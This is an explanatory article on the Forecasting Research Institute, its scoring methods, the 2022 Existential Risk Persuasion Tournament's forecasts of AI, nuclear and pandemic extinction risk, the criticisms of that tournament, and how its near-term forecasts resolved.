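# The Forecasting Research Institute's tournaments and expert panels on AI, and their use in policy

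## The institute, its forecasters and its methods

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects probability estimates about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other large risks. It questions both experts in these fields and generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts, and it publishes their estimates and their reasons. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who has spent his career studying the accuracy of expert judgement, founded FRI with several colleagues and is its chief scientist.

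The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) grew out of a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied for a grant to run it in the summer of 2021, after the COVID-19 pandemic had made such threats vivid. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, now FRI's research director, said that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of how likely people thought such threats were. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with more than 200 participants. FRI announced its launch that December, with a core team of Tetlock, Karger, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. Its launch post described earlier research on forecasting as a proof of concept. It proposed to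 fill gaps in the science, such as how to handle rare events and distant outcomes, and to fit forecasts to decisions that organisations and policymakers face.

FRI's main funder is the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. After supporting Tetlock's planning work in October 2021, it gave the new institute $6,305,675 over three years to develop forecasting "as a tool to improve public policy and reduce existential risk", according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. It gave a separate $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts who would forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. That description fits the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose first results FRI published in November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) lists the largest award, $10,080,000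 over three years, along with a $75,000 prize for the XPT report and two smaller grants. Together these come to about $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament, according to the recruitment post *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, when some critics doubted that the field justified its funding, but it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds.

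### Superforecasters, and why FRI also asks experts

Tetlock's early tournaments, published in 2005, gave evidence that political experts are poorly calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year forecasting contest on geopolitical and economic questions. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered with a team of online volunteers and won. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters competed. Part of Tetlock and Mellers's method was to pick out the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, and have them work together in teams.

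Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report that their programme's average error scores over more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of the comparison groups, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. They also roughly estimate that a superforecaster who correctly predicts half of the events that happen will raise false alarms on about 16% of those that do not, compared with about 31% for an ordinary forecaster.

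This record covers a narrower range of questions than the word "superforecaster" might suggest. IARPA wanted quick feedback, so its questions resolved within months, or a year or two at most, and its question writers aimed for events they thought between 10% and 90% likely, such as the fall of the Assad government in 2013 or the gap between German and Spanish bond yields. Human extinction by 2100 lies outside both limits. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his coauthors called superforecasting a "masquerade" where rare disasters are concerned. Tetlock and colleagues rejected the charge because the programme never set out to estimate such risks, but they conceded much of the substance. They wrote that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the superforecasters' advantage to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested at what point it disappears. *The Reasoning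 Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that superforecasters come from a pool of people who volunteered for this kind of exercise, and that real problems are seldom as neatly specified as tournament questions. It is also unknown whether people who forecast accurately over one year also do so over fifty. Big Think quotes an estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years even to begin to find out.

These gaps are one argument for asking domain experts as well. In a fast-moving field, people at the frontier may see what a generalist misses, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, though experts may also overrate the dangers they study. FRI's other reason is that officials already rely on experts, and a government report can cite a survey of them more easily than the odds on a public forecasting website. Karger said that policymakers and academics had told the institute they would love a peer-reviewed expert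 survey to cite. He also pointed to research by Michael Horowitz and coauthors on why US intelligence agencies left crowd forecasts out of their internal reporting even though the forecasts were accurate. Bureaucracy and weak incentives partly explained this, but decision-makers also wanted to know the reasoning behind a number before they would use it. FRI therefore asks participants for written rationales as well as probabilities. This is the institute's own account of what officials want, and it doesn't show whether they use the results.

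### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ada gives an 80% chance that a parliament will pass a bill by December, and Ben gives 60%. If the bill passes, Ada does better, scoring (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to Ben's (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it fails, she does worse because she was more confident, scoring 0.64 to Ben's 0.36. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so tournaments average the score over many.

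Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome means that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. Her report affects only the first term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

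The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If the disaster does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.00000001, which are both almost perfect. If it does happen, they score 0.98 and 0.9998, which are both very poor. Yet the hundredfold difference between their forecasts would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. Tetlock and colleagues mention logarithmic scoring as an alternative, because it very heavily penalizes anyone who gave a tiny probability to something that then occurs. That penalty still applies only if an event occurs. Karger observed that if people forecast a batch of one-in-a-billion events, most likely none of them will happen, so nobody will learn who was right.

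### Mean and median

A group's forecast depends on how one combines the individual answers, and with rare events that choice can matter more than anything the forecasters disagree about. Suppose five people estimate the chance of some catastrophe as 0.02%, 0.08%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 4.5%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1%. The mean is 1%, ten times as high, and nine tenths of it comes from one person. If that person had said 45%, the mean would have risen to about 9% and the median would not have changed.

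The mean and median of forecasts for a rare event can differ widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT data, converted participants' forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 into a yearly risk. After excluding answers of exactly zero, it found a mean of 0.120% and a median of 0.0129%. Which is more useful depends on the purpose. The median keeps a single careless or extreme answer from determining the result. The mean suits someone who multiplies the probability by the harm the disaster would cause and thinks each forecaster equally likely to be right, because the one forecaster at 4.5% should then affect the result. Readers therefore need to know whether a headline figure for a rare event is a mean or a median before they can interpret it.

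### Questions that nobody can score yet

A forecast for 2100 cannot be given a Brier score today because there is no outcome to compare it with, and if the event is human extinction, there may never be anyone to score it. For this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for such questions. They proposed adding intersubjective scoring, which judges forecasters by how well they predict what other forecasters will say. Much of FRI's work follows from the research agenda set out in this paper.

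Karger, Monrad and colleagues had already worked out a version of the idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two teams that do not communicate, and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. The hope is that each forecaster will expect the other team to work hard at finding the truth, and so will decide that her own best estimate of the truth is also her best guess at their median.

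Forecasters rewarded for matching each other's answers can also agree on careless ones. The paper imagines three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick web search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, no one would gain by changing her answer alone. The lazy solutions disappear under the assumptions that all participants know at least one of them always does the work and that they all expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

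Karger and colleagues list four ways in which the method can reward the wrong thing:

- A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased does best to copy the bias.
- Someone who has found evidence that the others will miss does best to ignore it. Large teams help here: if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
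- People can be lazy together, as in the example of the three forecasters.
- Friends on opposite teams can agree on their answers in advance.

A further weakness follows from the paper's mathematical model, in which each forecaster receives a noisy but unbiased signal of the true value and does best by reporting it. The argument depends on the signals being unbiased. If every signal were off by the same amount, for example because all the forecasters had read the same misleading literature, they would agree closely and win prizes even though their forecasts were wrong.

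The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all with answers due on 30 June. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, a second for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. Their median scores on a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, objects that participants were predicting a separate panel of proven forecasters rather than one another, so the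 experiment was closer to a test of a different technique. The larger difficulty is the time horizon. Predicting the superforecasters worked as a substitute for predicting the outcome because the superforecasters were good at questions with answers a few weeks off, and nobody knows whether they are good at questions about 2100.

The XPT used a simpler form, asking participants for their own forecasts and for their guesses at what superforecasters and experts would say. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, notes that those who guessed best gave lower estimates of extinction risk, and suggests that they plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. But participants may simply have assumed that others thought as they did, in which case those with typical views would guess better than those with unusual ones, whether or not their views were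 right.

### Conditional forecasts

Officials mostly want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another happens, for example the chance that COVID-19 deaths in a country pass some number if its government requires masks. Karger and colleagues warn against reading the difference between this forecast and one that assumes no mask rule as the effect of the rule, because governments are more likely to require masks when an outbreak is already bad.

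An invented example shows how far the comparison can mislead. A severe wave and a mild wave are equally likely, and without a mask rule they would kill 600,000 and 200,000 people respectively. The rule would cut deaths by a tenth in either case, and the government adopts it in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. A forecaster who knows this should expect 468,000 deaths if there is a rule and 280,000 if there is not. Both forecasts are correct, but subtracting one from the other would wrongly suggest that the rule causes 188,000 deaths.

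As a remedy, Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else as it is now, so that forecasters have no reason to read the policy as a sign of how bad things have become. They tried this during the pandemic with two teams of a dozen proven forecasters, who estimated the effect of 13 US government policies on COVID-19 deaths and whose scores depended on the other team's answers. They judge that the resulting ranking holds up in hindsight, but a Brier score can't verify it because no one can observe what would have happened under different policies.

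## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In the XPT, Karger, Tetlock and their colleagues asked experts and superforecasters the same questions about humanity's survival, then gave them months to try to persuade each other. Most earlier estimates came from individuals. The best known were in *The Precipice* (2020), where the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his own probabilities for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that many people cite Ord's table, although Ord knows less about each field it covers than specialists do. Estimates by different writers were also hard to compare, because "AI risk" could mean anything from a minor problem to human extinction.

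### Who took part

The organisers looked for experts by contacting university departments, company research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The organisers looked for superforecasters by writing to many of them personally and posting on the forum they share.

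The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The full report of 2023 divides the experts by field: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the totals, listing 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and so does Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. But Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so more than 80 must have taken part.

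Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning people willing to take part rather than a random sample of a defined profession. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement unusually focused on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Karger adds that the experts were perhaps younger than people would expect experts to be.

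The most worried experts may also have stayed away, preferring to work on reducing the risks rather than spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. If refusals of both kinds were common, the tournament would have understated the gap between the two populations, though the many effective altruists among the experts probably had the opposite effect.

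### What FRI asked

The tournament had 59 questions. All participants had to answer those about catastrophe and extinction, most of which asked for a probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost, and could answer more.

FRI defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Its definition of extinction also includes near-extinction. For AI, participants estimated the probability that it "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given date. Fewer than 5,000 survivors would be less than one in a million of the about eight billion people alive.

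The threshold mattered to the debate. One team observed that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, twice the number needed to avoid "extinction", and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. The definition also leaves out futures in which people survive in large numbers but lose control of what happens to them. Ord's term "existential catastrophe" covers these, because he defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

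Karger and his colleagues spent about six months on definitions so that people who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event. The definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was three pages long.

FRI left pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried that open discussion of how a pandemic might kill billions could spread dangerous ideas. FRI asked about pathogens only in a post-tournament survey, which most participants answered once. Participants therefore did not debate the pathogen forecasts below.

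### Four stages and two kinds of prize

In the first stage, each participant forecast alone. FRI then formed separate teams of superforecasters and of experts from all fields, and asked members to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters argued directly with each other. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Karger estimated that participants wrote more than five million words of rationales.

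FRI paid participants for accuracy and for persuasion. For questions that resolve by 2030, it set aside grant money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate anyone to work harder, so for later dates FRI used intersubjective scoring, which paid participants for closely predicting the two groups' answers. The persuasion prizes went to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

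On the long-run questions, participants could earn money for predicting what other people would say, but not for stating their own beliefs, which are the probabilities FRI mainly reports. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised and counts this as an advantage over ordinary expert surveys, but this applies only to the predictions about other people. In this respect the headline figures resemble those of an ordinary survey, though participants thought about their answers for much longer.

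About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The remaining 39 experts and 72 superforecasters completed all four stages.

### The forecasts

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The table breaks these forecasts down by cause. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that field. In the bottom row, it means experts from all fields. A dash marks a figure that neither Hadshar nor Karger gives.

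| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | – | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | 0.8% | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | 1% | – | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | – | 0.05% | 0.004% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 20% | 9.05% | 6% | 1% |

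Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They seem to have seen an AI catastrophe as much harder to survive, since dividing their median extinction forecast by their median catastrophe forecast gives about 2% for nuclear war and about 18% for AI. The AI experts' forecasts for AI give 25%, which isn't very different, so most of the two groups' disagreement about extinction from AI is already present in their forecasts of catastrophe. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians need not match what any single forecaster believed.

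FRI asked about total risk separately, so the bottom row is not the sum of the others. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from the five listed causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. Medians need not add up even if each person's forecasts do, and forecasters may also have considered causes not listed.

The size of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the superforecasters' figure, nearly the same ratio as for AI. Karger suggests that ratios matter more to someone who multiplies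 a probability by the size of the damage, and percentage points to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level such as 5%.

The AI experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction from AI were closer in ratio at longer time horizons, but further apart in percentage points. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. For 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 37. For 2100, the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', and the gap was 2.6 percentage points.

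The experts and superforecasters gave almost identical median probabilities of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids and solar flares, although the experts gave higher ones for some other risks. Karger had half expected the experts to be more worried about every risk, perhaps because they handled small probabilities badly, and he takes this result as evidence against that. Forecasters can estimate the rate of asteroid strikes from past ones, but they have no comparable record for AI. Within both groups, though, people who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear war and biological risks.

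Both groups gave much lower estimates than Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at one in six, including 10% from AI. His definition is broader and his period runs to 2120, so his numbers should be somewhat higher. Ord also considered engineered pathogens about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The nuclear experts' median of 0.55%, which comes from about a dozen people, is more than five times Ord's figure for nuclear war, even though extinction is the narrower outcome.

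### Agreement on AI progress and on spending

The groups were closer on how fast AI would advance. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. The median expert expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the median superforecaster by 2050. The groups disagreed more about how such systems would affect the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

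In a follow-up survey, FRI asked both groups for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. It described this technology as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Superforecasters answered 1% and AI experts 6%. The same people's earlier medians for extinction caused by AI, without that assumption, were 0.225% and 2%. With the assumption, the ratio between the groups' answers fell from about nine to six, while the gap in percentage points widened. The comparison is inexact because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause and did not define extinction.

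The two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, but they largely agreed on how to allocate resources. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nothing had yet been spent on them. Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, before and after the tournament, except that superforecasters put nuclear war first for the $50 billion afterwards. The superforecasters may have thought that AI was short of funds at the time even though nuclear weapons deserved more money overall.

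### How little the debate changed

Forecasts changed most clearly on extinction from AI by 2100. In the private first stage, the median forecast was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 because the experts lowered their median by more, but their figure was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters', down from twelve.

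Karger puts little weight even on this change. It passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the forecasts are independent, and they were not, because the forecasters had argued in teams for months. News about AI safety during those months could also have lowered the experts' estimates without any persuasion. Forecasts of total extinction risk and of AI risk by 2050 also converged somewhat, but large gaps remained. FRI could not measure convergence on the shorter-run questions because too few people had answered them at the start.

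Dropout makes the result harder to interpret. The final medians for AI include forecasts from 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, but only 39 experts from all fields finished the tournament, so the medians must include people who had left. Anyone who left early could not be persuaded later, which would hide some of the effect of debate. Karger accepts that this is a serious problem for measuring changes of mind, but thinks those who left would probably not have changed their forecasts much. He is less worried about the overall estimates, since those who stayed hardly changed theirs either.

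According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them did not want to change their answers.

### Participants' accounts

Several participants have described the debates, and few were surprised that the debates changed so little. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, found the first round of persuasion moderately productive. He thought discussion achieved very little after about two weeks, yet the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions out of 59 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have dropped most of the questions and argued about a few central ones, such as when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass human ability.

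McCluskey had one clear success, which shows what more focused debate might have achieved. A teammate doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect, and McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation. The teammate came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the teammate had other doubts of this kind that they never discussed.

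Readers collected other, harsher accounts under Hadshar's post. One participant said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, that it was barely better than ordinary internet argument, and that one member thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. Another saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A third partly disagreed and said that the best discussions came in the later stages.

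Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, and he would have preferred three to five. Another wanted video calls, because he had never changed his mind about anything so complicated in a comment thread. A third pointed out that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been working on the tournament for months, and nobody was required to post.

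These are the recollections of a handful of people who chose to write about the tournament, some of whom were in the same team. But the organisers' view is similar. Karger followed the discussions and saw excellent exchanges as well as some that reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one typical unproductive exchange, an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Karger cannot say what share of the debate was good. He maintains that the participants engaged more deeply than those in any earlier study of these risks. That may well be true, but the tournament could still be a weak test of whether careful argument can bring the two sides together. FRI's next project on AI risk, a structured debate among far fewer people, was partly a response to this criticism.

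### Those who predicted others best

Within both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers gave much lower estimates of risk. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the experts. The median for those five top experts was lower than the typical superforecaster's for extinction, but not for catastrophe, where it was 3%.

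Five people is a very small group, and skill at predicting other people's answers may have little to do with accuracy about the year 2100. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. This weakens the comparison, because superforecasters form a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, which gave them an advantage unrelated to knowledge of AI. Outcomes are a better test where they exist. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

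### What the public said, and how the question changed it

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Their median forecasts were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then surveyed the same people again, but showed them a list of known small probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI, about 600,000 times lower than before, and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

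It isn't clear which of the two answers, if either, shows what people believed. Being asked for a percentage may have led them to choose numbers between 1 and 99, and the list of probabilities may have led them to choose very small ones. When FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list in a later survey, several people picked the lowest one left. They may have handled small numbers poorly, or they may only have meant that the risk was tiny.

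FRI had not tried the same change on the tournament's participants. An FRI employee expected the effect on them to be smaller, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but an effect one-thousandth as large would still have changed the estimates by a factor of 600, far more than the eightfold gap between the groups.

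### The peer review and the journal version

In the summer of 2024, The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two anonymous reviews of FRI's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It later had Anthropic's AI model Claude compare the report with the journal version. The resulting *Deep Analysis* lists the reviewers' main concerns. They questioned the choice of experts, the lack of training for participants, the wording of questions about rare events and the handling of dropout. They also raised several statistical objections and asked for the data. The authors did not publish a reply.

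One concern was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. FRI had shown participants earlier estimates of each risk. A reader of Hadshar's post counted seven for AI, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that they had influenced the experts, whose median was not far from that figure. A participant who had put extinction from AI at 22% thought anchoring had instead held forecasts down, because people treated Ord's 10% as the extreme position and did not want to go beyond it. The tournament had no comparison group that forecast without seeing these estimates, so its results cannot show how the estimates affected the forecasts.

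The reviewers also objected that FRI's confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty. FRI calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the collected forecasts and measuring how much the median varies. This shows how much the result depends on which members of a group took part, but not how unsure each person was or how close the group is to the truth. For total extinction risk by 2100, the top of the superforecasters' interval was about twice the bottom. For the 15 general existential-risk experts, it was about five times the bottom. Both intervals look narrow compared with the public survey, where a change in the question shifted the answer by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

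*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. It condenses a report of more than 750 pages into 18 and has five authors instead of eleven. It adds a public package of data and code, and compares the XPT with the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise over several rounds. The XPT had borrowed from Delphi but did not keep people anonymous after the first stage. In the journal version, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues write that this "may have been a mistake", because people change their minds more easily when they have not committed themselves in public. Some participants had wanted the opposite, with smaller teams and direct conversation. The XPT used only one format, so its data cannot show which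 change would have worked better.

Karger and colleagues also offer a new interpretation of the stalemate. They argue that it would be puzzling for neither side to persuade the other if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less puzzling if people looked for support for what they already believed, which they could do more safely on questions whose answers lay far in the future. They report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. That fits their interpretation, but it would also happen if people with unusually high estimates assumed that others thought as they did.

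*Deep Analysis* gives only a 20% to 35% chance that The Unjournal's reviews influenced any of the revisions. That is an AI model's guess, but the dates support it, since the journal seems to have accepted the article only about three months after the reviews appeared. The journal's own referees could also easily have asked for the same changes. The statistical methods stayed the same. The article has less than the original report on how to ask about very rare events, and it adds no formal analysis of whether losing half the experts affected the results.

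## How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, and that September FRI published a study of how well participants had forecast them. The questions covered AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. FRI's summary of the study, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, counts 172 questions in the tournament instead of 59, presumably because it treats each target date as a separate question. The 38 are a little over a fifth of the 172.

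### Scores and baselines

Participants estimated the probability of an event on some questions and a quantity on others. For quantities, they gave several estimates with a probability attached to each. For the cost of the largest AI training run, for example, they gave five numbers, ranging from a cost they thought 95% likely to be exceeded to one they thought only 5% likely to be. FRI could use such answers to calculate how much probability a forecaster had assigned to the actual outcome.

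Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Among all the groups FRI compared, the most accurate led the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant.

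Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. XPT participants had months to work on their forecasts and teammates to correct them, so the comparison cannot show how much of their lead came from skill rather than effort.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but FRI found only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

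FRI's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can do well on such questions by predicting little change, so an expert can do only slightly better. The overall tie between experts and superforecasters may therefore be partly due to the choice of questions.

### AI progress

The groups did differ on AI. Participants forecast scores on three standard tests of language models: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). They also forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned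 to these outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a test score, the probability presumably covers that score or anything higher. A well-calibrated forecaster is surprised by high results about as often as by low ones, so over many questions these probabilities should average about 50%. The experts averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. On every question, the experts gave the outcome more than twice the probability the superforecasters did, but still less than 50%.

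The expert figures may come from very few people, because participants were required to answer only some of the shorter-run questions. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts nine AI experts who answered one of the tournament's other AI questions and five who answered another.

Participants may have expected slow progress partly because they expected low spending on training. The median superforecaster thought the largest training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and the median expert across all fields said $60 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the cost had already reached $60 million in 2023. Hadshar, who made this comparison, also collected the teams' reasoning. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others expected technology companies to cut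 their budgets, or thought developers would run short of text to train on. The superforecasters' long-run forecasts implied that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%, but it drew on research published after the tournament closed.

Forecasters had made a similar error in an earlier contest. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began comparing forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks with the results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. In the contest's second year, machine-learning researchers did better and superforecasters still guessed too low. That comparison drew on XPT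 forecasts, however, so only the first year is separate evidence.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other indicators of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that some forecasters expected 2025 scores of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in software, but the best systems reached about 80%. Across a wider range of measures, forecasters still underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026 by more than AI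 experts did.

### Climate technology

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

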